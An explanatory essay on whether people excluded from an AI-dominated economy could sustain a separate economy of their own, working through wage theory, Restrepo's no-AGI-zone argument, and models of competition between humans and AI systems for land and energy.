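# Can humans sustain a separate economy alongside an AI-dominated one?

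## The question and what would count as an answer

A separate economy is a group of people who meet most of their needs by producing for and trading with one another, and who trade little with the larger economy around them. The usual example is the Old Order Amish, who restrict modern technology and do much of their business among themselves. In an AI-dominated economy, AI systems would do most of the work, and most income would go to the owners of AI and computing power, or to the AI systems themselves. People with no job and no shares in such an economy would still have needs, skills and the ability to work, so they might go on working for each other. The question is whether they could sustain a separate economy by doing so.

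In the usual version of the scenario, nobody in the AI-dominated economy intends to harm the people outside it. Courts still enforce ownership of land, houses and savings, whoever the owner is. But many people can't earn a living by selling anything to the AI-dominated economy, and pensions, public income and charity don't make up the shortfall.

The assumption about property is optimistic, because it takes for granted that the law would go on protecting people who had lost most of their economic power. The assumption about transfers is pessimistic, because rich countries already pay out large sums in pensions and disability benefits, and a richer world could afford to pay more. The scenario is therefore useful for isolating the capacity of people without outside income to support themselves, not as a forecast. That capacity also bears on what AI safety researchers call gradual disempowerment,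 a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation.

### Wages and comparative advantage

Suppose ten workers in a bakery bake 1,000 loaves a day, and an eleventh brings the total to 1,060. If each loaf earns $2 after flour and fuel, the eleventh worker adds $120 a day, and the owner loses money by paying more than that. Paying much less doesn't work for long, because another bakery can offer more. Wages therefore settle near the value of the output that one extra worker adds. Economists call that added output the marginal product of labour. If output is F(K, L), where K stands for machines and buildings and L for labour, the wage is roughly the price of the product times ∂F/∂L. Machines have mostly raised the marginal product of labour. With a second oven, for example, the eleventh worker might add 90 loaves instead of 60.

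A machine that can do the whole job, however, caps the worker's wage at roughly what the machine costs. If a robot can do a baker's day of work for $15, all costs included, no owner will pay a baker much more than $15 a day, however many loaves the baker makes. The cap falls whenever chips, robots or electricity get cheaper.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, Matthew Barnett argues that wages could fall below what people need to survive. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical tasks and any new ones that people think up later. This definition rules out the usual reply that displaced workers will move into new kinds of job. The argument also depends on there being some essential input, such as land, that investment cannot quickly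 expand. If that input is fixed while AI labour grows without limit, each extra worker, human or AI, adds less and less to output.

The standard objection appeals to comparative advantage. People have a comparative advantage in producing something if they can do it while giving up less of other things than others would, even if those others are better at producing everything. An invented example shows what this does and doesn't imply.

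| | Pages translated per hour | Drawings per hour | Cost of one drawing, in pages forgone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| Person | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The AI system is hundreds of times better at both tasks, but it gives up half a drawing for every page it translates, while the person gives up only a quarter of one. If a page trades for more than a quarter of a drawing and less than half, both sides gain when the person translates and buys drawings from the AI system. The person then gets between one and two drawings for an hour of translating, instead of the one they could have drawn in that time. There would be no gain from trade only if both gave up the same amount of drawing per page.

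Now put money on it. If the AI system costs $1 an hour to run, it can produce the person's four pages for 0.4 cents, so that is the most anyone will pay for the person's hour. Comparative advantage settles who should do what. It leaves the level of pay to be whatever it turns out to be. (Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after tractors arrived, and Europe now has about a tenth as many as in 1890.)

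A wage of 0.4 cents would be no hardship if everything else had become equally cheap, and in the example it buys more drawings than the person could have drawn. But goods such as bread and housing require land and energy, which AI firms may also want, so their prices might not fall along with the price of a translation.

The example also explains how the AI-dominated economy might buy nothing from people even if the textbook is right. Hiring the person saves the buyer at most 0.4 cents. If finding that person, sending the work over and checking it costs more than that, the trade doesn't happen.

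Some buyers will want a human specifically, in sport, on stage or as company. Such jobs could be numerous and even well paid. But if people earned money only by entertaining one another and bought all their groceries from automated farms, their money would soon run out. Some of them would also need income from dividends or transfers. Alternatively, people could buy their groceries from one another too. This is the starting point of the floor argument, which is the claim that workers as a group cannot end up poorer than before AI because they could always go back to producing for one another.

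### Who is outside, and how far outside

Discussions of separate economies tend to conflate three groups of people. Some want a job but cannot find one that pays enough to live on. Some withdraw by choice, as the Amish do from much of modern technology, but could still sell their labour or furniture to outsiders. Others do no paid work and live on dividends or public transfers. They are customers of the AI-dominated economy, perhaps comfortable ones. They may keep hens and swap eggs with their neighbours, but they can buy eggs from a shop if the hens die.

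Evidence from one case can easily mislead when applied to another. We can learn something about discipline and shared belief from a religious community that thrives on farm sales to outsiders, but rather little about people whom no outsider will pay.

A group must pay for what it buys from outside with income from outside sales, transfers and dividends, or by spending savings and selling property. For people who are shut out, outside sales are close to nothing and transfers are nothing by assumption, which leaves savings and property, and these run out. They will then stop buying cheap AI-made goods because they can't pay for them. Stopping earlier, while they still own something, takes willpower. A robot-made coat costs less than one made by a neighbour, so each household gains by buying it, but the household may raise the money by selling a field that the group would later need.

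Separation also comes in degrees. At the extreme is autarky, with no outside trade at all, where a group makes its own needles, antibiotics and pump parts or does without. A less extreme community grows its food, builds its houses, and sells a small surplus to pay for metal and medicine. Both count as separate economies. A household that works for neighbours in the evenings and for an outside employer by day does not, though it takes part in one. A town is less separate still if its residents buy vegetables and haircuts with a community currency but pay for rent, fuel and taxes in national money. A community currency is money issued by and for a local or membership group, used alongside the national currency. The share of members' consumption that comes from outside is a rough measure of how separate a group is. Most of the well-documented experiments with local money involve little separation,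 whereas the scenario would push people towards autarky.

### AI systems trading among themselves

The separation could also start with the AI systems. An economy is a network of traders, with denser links within firms and countries than between them. If AI systems can find each other, agree on terms and settle payment far more cheaply than they could with people, most new links will form between AI systems. People might keep their accounts and contracts with AI systems while nearly all important economic activity took place among the AI systems themselves.

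Adam Smith's point about the size of markets, however, favours staying connected. More traders allow finer specialisation, which makes goods cheaper, so everyone gains something. But if a few million poor customers left a vast AI-dominated economy, it would lose very little, while they would lose access to nearly all existing specialisation.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes an extreme version of this in *Ascended Economy?*, an essay he labels as speculation. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent buys one of the cars. Alexander then replaces these people one at a time, until an algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, software runs the firm, an automated fund owns it, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for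 other automated firms. Each replacement makes business sense, but after the last one the economy still has mines, factories and growth, none of which serves any person. In his smallest version, which has only two firms, one turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each takes the other's product as payment.

Alexander then argues against himself. The first companies existed to sell to people, the next to sell to those companies, and so on, so the chain should end in human demand however long it gets. By the same reasoning, humans should remain the "stockholders of last resort", though he questions whether this is right. He can imagine exceptions, such as a closed loop that forms by accident or small mismatches that add up over a hundred layers of firms supplying firms. He doubts that the future will look like this anyway, mainly because he expects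 superintelligence to arrive before anyone could build an economy around it.

The argument about stockholders is good, but it only concerns humans as a group. A thousand very rich owners would be enough for it to hold, and everyone else could still be shut out as completely as if no human owned anything.

More recent work deals with AI agents that already exist, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) sorts economies of such agents by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how permeable their boundary with the human economy is. By default, agents join the existing economy. A sealed boundary would probably take deliberate design, and the paper's reason for one is that it would keep instability among the agents from spreading to people. That is a fair reason, but the boundary would not give people an income, and both economies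 would still use the same land and electricity.

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep running. Without any economic instructions, the agents produced things, exchanged them, gave each other temporary support and bargained over access to opportunities. But the experimenters imposed the scarcity, and current agents learn from human text that is full of buying and selling. The result is therefore decent evidence that agents can trade with each other when they have to, but weak evidence that they would come to prefer trading with each other to trading with us.

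### Five tests

"Sustain" could mean surviving one bad winter or lasting for centuries. For this scenario, a separate economy sustains itself if it passes five tests.

1. It feeds and houses its members, in poor harvest years as well as good ones, at a level that people will put up with.
2. It keeps up its tools and skills. Pumps wear out, and the people who know how to mend them grow old. A community can look healthy for ten years on machinery that it bought while it still had outside income.
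3. It lasts beyond a generation. Founders often share a crisis or a conviction. Their children have to decide to stay without it.
4. It does not live on outside subsidy, meaning anything of value that comes in without payment and that the group could not do without. Food parcels and government grants count. Land that members owned from the start does not.
5. It can defend its claim to resources: in court, at the tax office, and in the market, where richer buyers may bid for the same fields.

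These tests are demanding. Many small countries would fail the second on their own, because they import nearly all their machinery and pay for it with exports. A separate economy of people who are shut out has no such exports. A group that passed only the first test, for five years, might still carry its members through a bad transition. That would be valuable, but it is a much smaller claim than that humans can sustain a separate economy.

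No community has yet faced all five problems alongside an AI-dominated economy. The evidence has to come from groups that faced one or two of them, nearly always alongside an economy that still had some use for their labour.

### How far off the scenario is in late 2026

US employment looks nothing like the scenario. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that 163.6 million people were employed in October, or 59.3% of the population aged 16 and over outside institutions and the armed forces. Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*), yet unemployment fell to 4%. The job loss is too small to mean much, because the Bureau treats a monthly change in payrolls as statistically significant only if it is about 122,000 or more.

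Unemployment is low, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the labour force shrank by a million over the year and that hourly wages rose by 3% while prices rose by 3.7%. Lower immigration explains at least part of the fall in the labour force. Some people may also have given up looking for work, but the Bureau directly counts those who want a job and have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. In October there were 448,000 of these discouraged workers, about one for every 365 people in work.

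AI capability has moved much faster than employment. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients once paid professionals to do, from architecture to animation, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, with over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. When the index was released in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the figure was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The AI company Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) singles out the index as a test on which the model improved greatly over the company's Opus 5.5.

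The costs matter as much as the scores because they set the cap on wages. The average project in the index took a professional about 25 hours and was worth a little under $600. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed the best model a budget of $150 per project. When the model succeeds, it therefore costs at most about $6 for each hour of human work it replaces, compared with roughly $23 for the human. But it failed on most projects, and a client has to pay for failures too, so the real cap in July was higher, though it has presumably fallen since.

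However, freelance projects are a favourable test for AI because they come with a clear brief, need little contact with other people and involve no physical work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue for similar reasons that even high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions from end to end. Their caution has held up so far. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

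## Why trade among people could protect living standards

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has formalized the floor argument, that workers can always fall back on producing for one another. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work and computing power grows without limit. He proves that in this model workers' total wages never fall below their level before AI (Proposition 6).

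### What an hour of work is worth

In Restrepo's model, the economy's output comes from many kinds of work. People can do each kind and, once AGI exists, so can compute, by which Restrepo means the economy's computing power, plus energy and machinery where the work is physical. He writes α for the amount of compute needed to replicate one unit of human work. Before AGI, α is infinite. AGI makes it finite for every kind of work, including therapy and surgery, though it may still be enormous.

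Compute is limited at any moment, so using some of it to replace a nurse means not using it elsewhere. Suppose that replicating an hour of nursing takes 200 units of compute, and that each unit would add 15 cents of output in its next best use. Replacing the nurse then costs $30 an hour in lost output, which caps the nurse's wage at $30 an hour.

Restrepo's general formula for the long-run wage is A × CEU. A is the output that one more unit of compute would add, and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the compute needed to replicate the worker at their hardest-to-replicate task. Some work, perhaps live music or hospitality, may never be worth automating, but it pays less than the formula gives, because somebody would automate it if it paid more.

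The translator example did not specify the price of bread. In Restrepo's model, bread is made only from compute and labour. As compute gets cheaper, so does bread, and the amount of bread that a unit of compute can produce levels off above zero. The cap, measured in goods, therefore eventually stops falling. Proposition 6 concerns the minimum level at which it can settle.

### The no-AGI zone

In the model, people do all the work before AGI, and all income comes from wages. Suppose the average worker makes 10 units of goods a day and earns 10. After AGI arrives, the average wage becomes an unknown amount, W.

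Now suppose a small group of workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, moves into what Restrepo calls a no-AGI zone, where they work just as everybody did before. He assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that a hundredth of the inputs produces a hundredth of the output, so each worker in the group still makes 10 units. The economy they left loses what each worker was adding to it, which under competition equals the worker's wage, W. The move therefore changes total output by 10 − W per worker.

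But a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its workers and compute, because anyone who found a better arrangement could profit from it. No move can raise total output, so 10 − W cannot be positive, which means W must be at least 10.

If the market wage were 6, each worker who moved to the zone would add 4 units to total output. An employer could hire people at 7, have them work in the old way, sell the 10 units each one makes, and keep 3 per worker. Other employers would then offer more, until the wage reached 10. Workers could also work for themselves and keep all 10 units. So 6 cannot be a competitive wage.

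Nobody has to live in the zone for this to work. If the AI-dominated economy pays people 12, the zone stays empty. If it pays them nothing because hiring them is more trouble than it is worth, they can all move to the zone and make 10. The argument therefore holds even if people are completely excluded from the AI-dominated economy, unlike arguments that rely on comparative advantage. For example, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a Noahpinion essay by the economist Noah Smith, good human jobs depend on limits to AI that don't apply to people, such as a shortage of compute. The zone would work just as well if compute were practically free.

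### Total wages and individual wages

Proposition 6 is about the sum of all wages, so some workers can still lose. In an invented example, an economy has 100 builders and 25 engineers, and its hourly output in dollars is 80 × √(builders × engineers). Output is zero if either kind of work is missing. Engineers are scarcer, so competition sets their wage at $80 an hour and builders' at $20. After AGI arrives, one unit of compute can replace either a builder or an engineer for an hour, and the economy has 9,875 units.

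| | Before AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builder's hourly wage | $20 | $40 |
| Engineer's hourly wage | $80 | $40 |
| All wages, per hour | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Total output, per hour | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| Wages as a share of output | 100% | 1.25% |

Total wages rose by a quarter, in line with the proposition, but the engineers' pay fell by half because AI ended the scarcity that had earned them a premium.

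The engineers can't use the zone to get their old pay back. In the old economy each engineer worked with four builders, and builders now earn $40 an hour outside. An engineer and four builders in the zone would make $160 an hour, but matching the builders' outside pay would take all of it. The engineer's best option is to hire only one builder, which leaves the engineer $40 an hour, no more than the wage outside. So the fallback protects the average worker, but those who have done worst from AI can use it only if people who have done better agree to join them.

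People in the scenario of exclusion would have a similar problem, because they are unlikely to have a representative mix of skills. If drivers and clerks lose their jobs years before surgeons and electricians do, the zone will be short of surgeons and electricians. Retraining would help, but it takes years. Restrepo also finds that the speed of the losses depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, total wages climb steadily and people gradually leave each automated task. If compute is plentiful and the limit is what AI can do, pay in an occupation drops suddenly when its last task becomes automatable.

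The bottom row of the table shows the other half of Restrepo's result, that more compute would push labour's share of output lower still while both wages stayed at $40. By the estimates he cites, a human brain performs at most about 10^18 operations a second, so all human brains together manage around 10^28, whereas the world's computers might eventually reach 10^54. Labour's share of income would then be practically zero. Fortune's (2026) coverage of the chapter stresses that workers can survive automation without sharing in the growth that follows. This matters in practice as soon as workers and the owners of compute want to buy the same thing.

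### Testing the premises

The proof requires a representative group, constant returns to scale, competitive markets, and access to the old tools and knowledge. It also requires that labour and compute be the only scarce inputs. Restrepo grants that the logic fails without this last condition, because the zone would have to compete with the AI-dominated economy for any other finite resource, such as land.

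Constant returns to scale are a reasonable assumption for bakeries but a poor one for chip factories or medical schools, which can't shrink to a hundredth of their size and still work. The proof requires a group small enough, relative to the workforce, that its departure hardly affects the value of the remaining workers, but large enough to reproduce the old economy at a smaller scale. One per cent of current US workers is about 1.6 million people. That is enough to run hospitals and sawmills, but probably not enough to also make everything they buy.

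Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, point out that his formula for output includes people's preferences as well as production, so constant returns have to hold for both. They doubt this is realistic, because people spend their money differently as they get richer and value some goods mainly for being better than what others have. In the zone, 10 units of goods might therefore feel like less if the neighbours had 10,000. The objection is fair, but it matters less for food than for goods that confer status.

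Their worry about competition is more serious. If the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, workers' pay might no longer reflect the value they add. A self-sufficient zone wouldn't depend on bad employers, but it would still need the freedom to produce and trade.

The premise about knowledge deserves more attention. Proposition 6 holds at every future date, so it assumes that people a century from now could still do today's jobs with today's methods. That would be hard to justify if AI systems had been doing those jobs for eighty years. The fallback of trade among people is strongest when AGI arrives and weakens as people who remember the old work retire.

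### Which past, and whose tools?

Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo does, mainly because he compares the world after AGI with a world that had no automation at all. Today's economy already has a great deal of automation, so his comparison doesn't show whether workers would be poorer than they are now. Thompson and colleagues cite work by Thompson and the economist David Autor, which finds that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of people's jobs.

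The zone argument can start from today's economy instead, but it is then weaker. Suppose a worker with a machine makes 10 units a day, of which 4 go to the machine's owner and 6 to the worker. To live as they do now, people in the zone need the same machines. If the rent is still 4, workers keep 6 and their living standards don't fall. But if the rent has risen to 7, because the steel, chips and factory time that go into the machines are more profitable to use in data centres, workers keep 3, half of what they had.

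People could also give up the machines and work by hand. Proposition 6 guarantees only what they would earn that way, which might be very low for people used to modern wages. Guaranteeing today's living standards also requires that the tools people work with don't become more expensive. In Restrepo's model, a sudden arrival of new AI capabilities can temporarily push total wages below the level they had reached, although never below the level without any automation.

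Whether tools become more expensive is the central question in an older line of theory. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, ask whether any new technology could harm all workers, or the average worker. In their simplest version there is one good, which can serve as food or as machinery. Wages are what remains of output after paying for materials and capital:

wL = F(L, X, K, θ) − X − (r + δ)K

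Here w is the wage, L labour, X materials, K capital, r the interest rate, δ the rate at which capital wears out, and θ the state of technology. Better technology raises F. Firms then buy more machines, but each extra machine adds only as much as it costs, so these purchases cancel out. If r stays the same, the owners of capital can't claim the gain either, because anyone who asks for a higher return loses business to new machines that earn the old return. The equation reduces to L × dw/dθ = ∂F/∂θ, which is positive. The whole gain goes to labour because labour is the only input that nobody can produce more of.

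Caselli and Manning get three results for an economy with many goods and many kinds of worker. The average real wage rises as long as machinery doesn't become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show machinery getting relatively cheaper. At least one group of workers must gain even if that condition fails. If people can move freely between occupations, every group gains. Where some workers lose, a tax on the winners could compensate them. In the example of the builders and engineers, taking $10 an hour from each builder would restore the engineers to $80 and still leave builders with $30, 50% more than before AI.

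Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the central idea to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI. Simon expressed it as w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1, where w is the hourly wage, r is the interest rate, and a and b are the labour and capital needed to make one unit of output. Suppose that a unit takes 0.05 hours of labour and 0.5 units of capital, and that interest is 10%. Capital then costs 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for labour, a wage of 9 units an hour. If a new technique cuts the capital needed to 0.4, the wage rises to 11.2. But if the interest rate also rises to 60%, the wage falls to 7.2. Any rate above 37.5% leaves workers worse off than before the new technique.

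AI that can do all work could well push interest rates up, because savers would have something very profitable to put their money into. Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason why new technology would do this, which was understandable in 2017. Even Simon noted that technology could lower wages by making capital scarce. In a comment under the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll mentions a project with Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo himself that overturns the result by assuming that the supply of capital cannot expand freely at a constant return.

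*Robot Arithmetic* has a further weakness as support for the floor argument. Its theorem depends on labour being scarce, but if robots were as good as people, factories could produce more labour. Caselli and Manning acknowledge that wages and all prices would then fall to zero, and that their method is poorly suited to studying this case. So their model includes ordinary machines but doesn't properly cover AGI, while Restrepo's covers AGI but leaves out ordinary machines. A model of the separate economy would need both, since its members would use ovens and tractors made of steel that the AI economy might also want.

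### Do economists believe it?

The podcast discussion *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* contains the most direct criticism of the idea that people could sustain a separate economy. In a long exchange about Restrepo's chapter, Andrey Fradkin calls the claim that people could simply recreate their own economy "a ridiculous argument". Seth Benzell, whose doctoral committee included Restrepo, objects that a powerful AI might use up the resources first. He adds that the model leaves out investment in tools for humans, so it can't show what happens when building a robot means not building a computer for a person to use.

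Benzell and Fradkin still think wages will probably rise. Before going through the model, Benzell put the chance at 70% that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin put it at 80%. After discussing the model, Benzell moved to 71%. He hopes there will be some essential work that only humans can do. Unlike Restrepo's argument, this one depends on someone outside the human economy continuing to pay for human work.

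A researcher who co-wrote *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a paper in favour of giving AI systems some basic legal rights, has compared people to South Korea and AI systems to the US. Koreans kept trading with each other while they traded with America. Trade with America raised incomes throughout Korea, even in businesses that exported nothing, because technology spread and local employers had to compete with exporters for workers. Koreans remained poorer than Americans but became far richer than they had been. Humans might likewise end up with a tiny share of a vast economy and still live very well.

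The analogy makes it plausible that people would keep trading among themselves, but not that their incomes would rise. Korea's incomes rose because it sold things that Americans wanted and could not get more cheaply at home. American firms couldn't create more American workers, whereas AI firms will be able to create more AI workers whenever it is profitable. People shut out of the AI economy would be like a Korea without exports, with a home market but without the trade that made Koreans rich. South Korea also had its own government, which could decide who was allowed to buy Korean land.

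## Competition for land, energy and materials

The floor argument is most likely to fail because of competition for resources. Workers who move into Restrepo's no-AGI zone bring only their labour and the old ways of working, but real people would also need farmland, electricity and steel. If AI firms want the same things and nobody can readily make more of them, people in the zone must either own what they need or outbid the AI firms for it.

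### A tenant and an owner

Suppose a person working one hectare grows 12 units of food a year. The hectare rents for 2 units, so a tenant keeps 10. If AI firms then offer 15 units a year in rent, a tenant who handed over the whole harvest would still be 3 units short. A farmer who owns the hectare can keep farming it for 12 units or lease it out for 15.

If a tenant has 12 units for the year and needs 8 of them to live on, any rent above 4 is too high. The rent therefore becomes unaffordable long before it reaches 15.

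A bidder may pay more for a field than a person can grow on it if the bidder farms more productively. An automated farm that gets 40 units from a hectare and spends 20 on machines and power can pay 15 in rent and still make a profit of 5. Food could therefore be more plentiful than ever while former tenants had no land to grow it on and no means of buying it.

The proof of Proposition 6 fails with the same numbers, because a worker who moves to the zone now takes a hectare too. The move adds 12 units, and the rest of the economy loses the worker's wage plus the 15 units the hectare was earning. Since no move can raise total output, the wage plus 15 must be at least 12, which is true even if the wage is zero.

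Part of the result still holds, according to a footnote to Restrepo's chapter. Wages and rent together came to 12 units before AI, and the same inequality implies that they can never fall below that. Restrepo therefore argues that AI could not make people collectively worse off, even if they got none of the income from compute, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

The guarantee applies to the group's total, not to each member's share. Everyone has their own labour, but a few people can own most of the land. If a landlord has a thousand hectares and a thousand tenants, the guarantee still holds when the landlord collects 15,000 units and the tenants get nothing. What its members own may therefore matter more to a separate economy than how well they work.

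### Wages and rents as AI grows

Barnett's essay for Epoch AI puts land into a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Here Y is output, A the level of technology, L labour (human and AI together), K capital and W land. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling all three inputs doubles output. But the amount of land is fixed, so if labour and capital both grow n-fold, output grows only by a factor of n^(1−c). The wage equals the marginal product of labour, a × Y/L, so it falls by a factor of n^c.

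Suppose c is 0.1, so landowners receive a tenth of all income, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold. Output rises about 500-fold and wages fall by half. Rent per hectare, c × Y/W, also rises about 500-fold.

The fall in wages looks manageable, since doubling A, the level of technology, would cancel it. The rise in rents is the bigger problem for a separate economy. An hour's wage now rents a thousandth as much land as before, and better technology wouldn't change that, because A raises wages and rents in the same proportion in this formula. This matters a great deal to people who have to grow their own food on rented land, though it might not matter to those who buy theirs from automated farms.

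Wages rise as long as technology improves fast enough to offset crowding, which means that A must grow faster than c times the growth rate of labour and capital. If c is 0.1 and AI labour and capital grow by 30% a year, technology has to improve by nearly 3% a year to keep wages level. Barnett thinks it could well do so for many years, partly because AI systems would also do research, but he doesn't think it can last. Even 1% a year, kept up for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, any further growth in labour and capital would lower wages.

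That argument is convincing over the next 30,000 years, but it is little help in predicting the next few decades. For the near term, Barnett relies on a different bottleneck, the equipment that AI workers need. AI workers could multiply much faster than this equipment, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be a huge job. In January 2025 he guessed there was a 1 in 3 chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These forecasts cover only wages, and he expects most people to live well on investments, welfare and charity, which people in the exclusion scenario don't have.

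Barnett compares the long-run outcome to the world before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth on limited farmland kept most people close to subsistence, as Thomas Malthus described in 1798. In Malthus's world, however, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people died or had fewer children, labour became scarce, and wages recovered. AI prevents that recovery. If the wage is too low to feed a person but still covers the electricity for an AI system, AI firms will keep adding AI workers while the human population shrinks.

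### Two populations on the same land

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, builds a model around this idea. It treats people and machines as two populations that both supply labour and both use up resources. People need food and housing, and machines need electricity and chips. Each population has a subsistence level of consumption at which its numbers stay constant. With more it grows, and with less it shrinks. In the simplest version, output is

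Y = T^α × (Aₕ Lₕ + Aₘ Lₘ)^(1−α)

where T is a fixed input such as land, Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities. The plus sign means that machines can do anything people can.

If machines are not very productive, each one uses up more than it adds, so the land supports the most people when there are no machines. Once machines are productive enough to produce more than their upkeep, the land can support more people with them than without them, but whether it does depends on who owns the land.

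To show the size of the effect, the table gives the long-run outcomes for an invented example in which α is 1/2, people and machines need the same upkeep, and each machine is ten times as productive as a person.

| | People the land supports | Wage, as a share of subsistence | Total output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No machines | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| Machines, and people own all the land | 278 | 10% | 500 |
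| Machines, and people own 21% of the land | 100 | 6% | 900 |
| Machines, and people own no land | 0 | 5% | 1,000 |

In every row, wages alone are too low to live on, and people survive only where they also collect rent. Owning about a fifth of the land is enough to support the original population, and owning all of it supports nearly three times as many people. Korinek remarks that in that case the machines could be legally free and would still be "emancipated but broke", since they earn only their upkeep.

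Total output is highest when there are no people left. An economist who watched only GDP would see nothing wrong.

His general result is worse for people than the example. He concludes that as machines become ever more productive, human wages and numbers fall towards zero unless people keep all the fixed inputs, AI systems have no use for the fixed inputs people need, or AI systems need something that requires human labour. The last exception doesn't apply if AI can do all work. The example turns out better because it holds people's share of the land constant. Their fifth of the land becomes more valuable as output grows, so they can live on it indefinitely if they keep it, but there is a danger that they won't.

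### Why people might sell

In 2017 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz described how competition between humans and AI systems for resources might develop. At first, AI systems compete for things like silicon that are of little interest to most people, and people benefit from cheap goods. As AI systems multiply, they start bidding for land and energy, which become too expensive for anyone living on a human income. The human population could then shrink even without starvation, as more and more people decide they can't afford the space and education they would want for their children.

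Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why people would sell what they own. AI systems may be more patient than people, and they may earn more from the same land and so offer a higher price. In the hectare example, an owner who farms for 12 turns down 15 every year. The owner's children may see it differently, as may an owner with hospital bills. (Amish families already face high prices for farmland, although the rival buyers are human.)

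Korinek and Stiglitz propose barring transfers of human-owned land to AI systems, so that people could keep using it however high its price rose. Because energy is used up, people would need permanent rights to a regular supply. They call this arrangement a human "reservation", and it is close to what a separate economy with a secure land base would look like. They also mention the alternative of giving everyone an income that rises with the price of land and energy. They acknowledge that both approaches depend on AI systems respecting the law.

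A land tax could pay for the income. Taxing wages or machines discourages people from working or building machines, but taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land. For this reason, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that AI could leave everyone better off even where land is scarce, as long as governments can tax the rents. This seems right as economics, but the tenants would be relying on the government rather than on their own economy. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), which presents a later version of the model, lists subsistence incomes and reservations as long-run policies, along with steering technological progress.

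### Horses

People who expect AI to make workers redundant often cite horses as a precedent. In the early twentieth century, American farmers used roughly a quarter of their cropland to feed horses and mules. Once tractors could do the work for less than the cost of the feed, farmers bought tractors and the land went to other uses. Oats were not scarce, but the horses had no claim to them once their work was no longer worth the price.

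The comparison with horses fits tenants well but landowners poorly. If horses had owned their pastures and been able to defend that ownership in court, they would have kept their grazing land even after tractors replaced them. People can also work for each other, refuse to sell, and vote, and they decide for themselves whether to have children, whereas farmers decided whether horses bred.

A few horses have something like a reservation. Since 1971, a federal law has protected wild horses and burros on public land in the American West. Tens of thousands of them live there and do no work for anyone. Although the horses have a legal right to the land, the government decides how many it should support and rounds up thousands in a typical year, partly because they compete with cattle for forage.

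### Could the supply grow?

Fixed inputs may be less fixed than these models assume. The economist Philip Trammell argues that full automation reliably lowers wages under two conditions. AI must be a nearly perfect substitute for human labour, and doubling labour and capital must yield less than double the output, typically because natural resources run short. Barnett replied that these were almost exactly his own conditions, and that he finds them fairly plausible. Trammell thinks the second holds only weakly at present, because only a small share of today's income goes to the owners of natural resources. But he limits this judgement to economies not too different from the current one, which would exclude an economy with a thousand times as much labour and capital. If technology can't easily provide substitutes for land, land's share of income will also rise as it becomes scarcer.

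However, a rising price encourages people to economise. Korinek and Stiglitz note that if land became the main constraint, inventors would eventually concentrate on getting more out of each hectare. A farmer who could grow 30 units instead of 12 could pay a rent of 15. This would help a separate economy if its members could use the new methods, but probably not if the methods required robots they couldn't afford.

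New energy supplies would help too, and Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both energy and land. Human energy use equals roughly 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the earth, less than the 0.1% that Korinek and Stiglitz estimate. But collecting sunlight takes space, and flat, sunny land near a power line is often good for crops as well.

AI firms might also prefer places where people can't live. A data centre doesn't need rain or topsoil, so it could go in a desert, on the ocean or eventually in space. If AI firms had no use for farmland at all, people would be safe under one of Korinek's exceptions. Even if they had some use for it, the cost of the next best site would limit what they would pay. If a firm could get an equally good site in orbit for the equivalent of 3 units a year, it would not pay much more than that for the hectare, and the tenant could stay. If the orbital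 site cost 10, the tenant would have to leave. Abundant space would therefore protect tenants only if it became cheap to use soon enough. The argument also doesn't apply to automated farms, which need the same soil and rain as the tenant.

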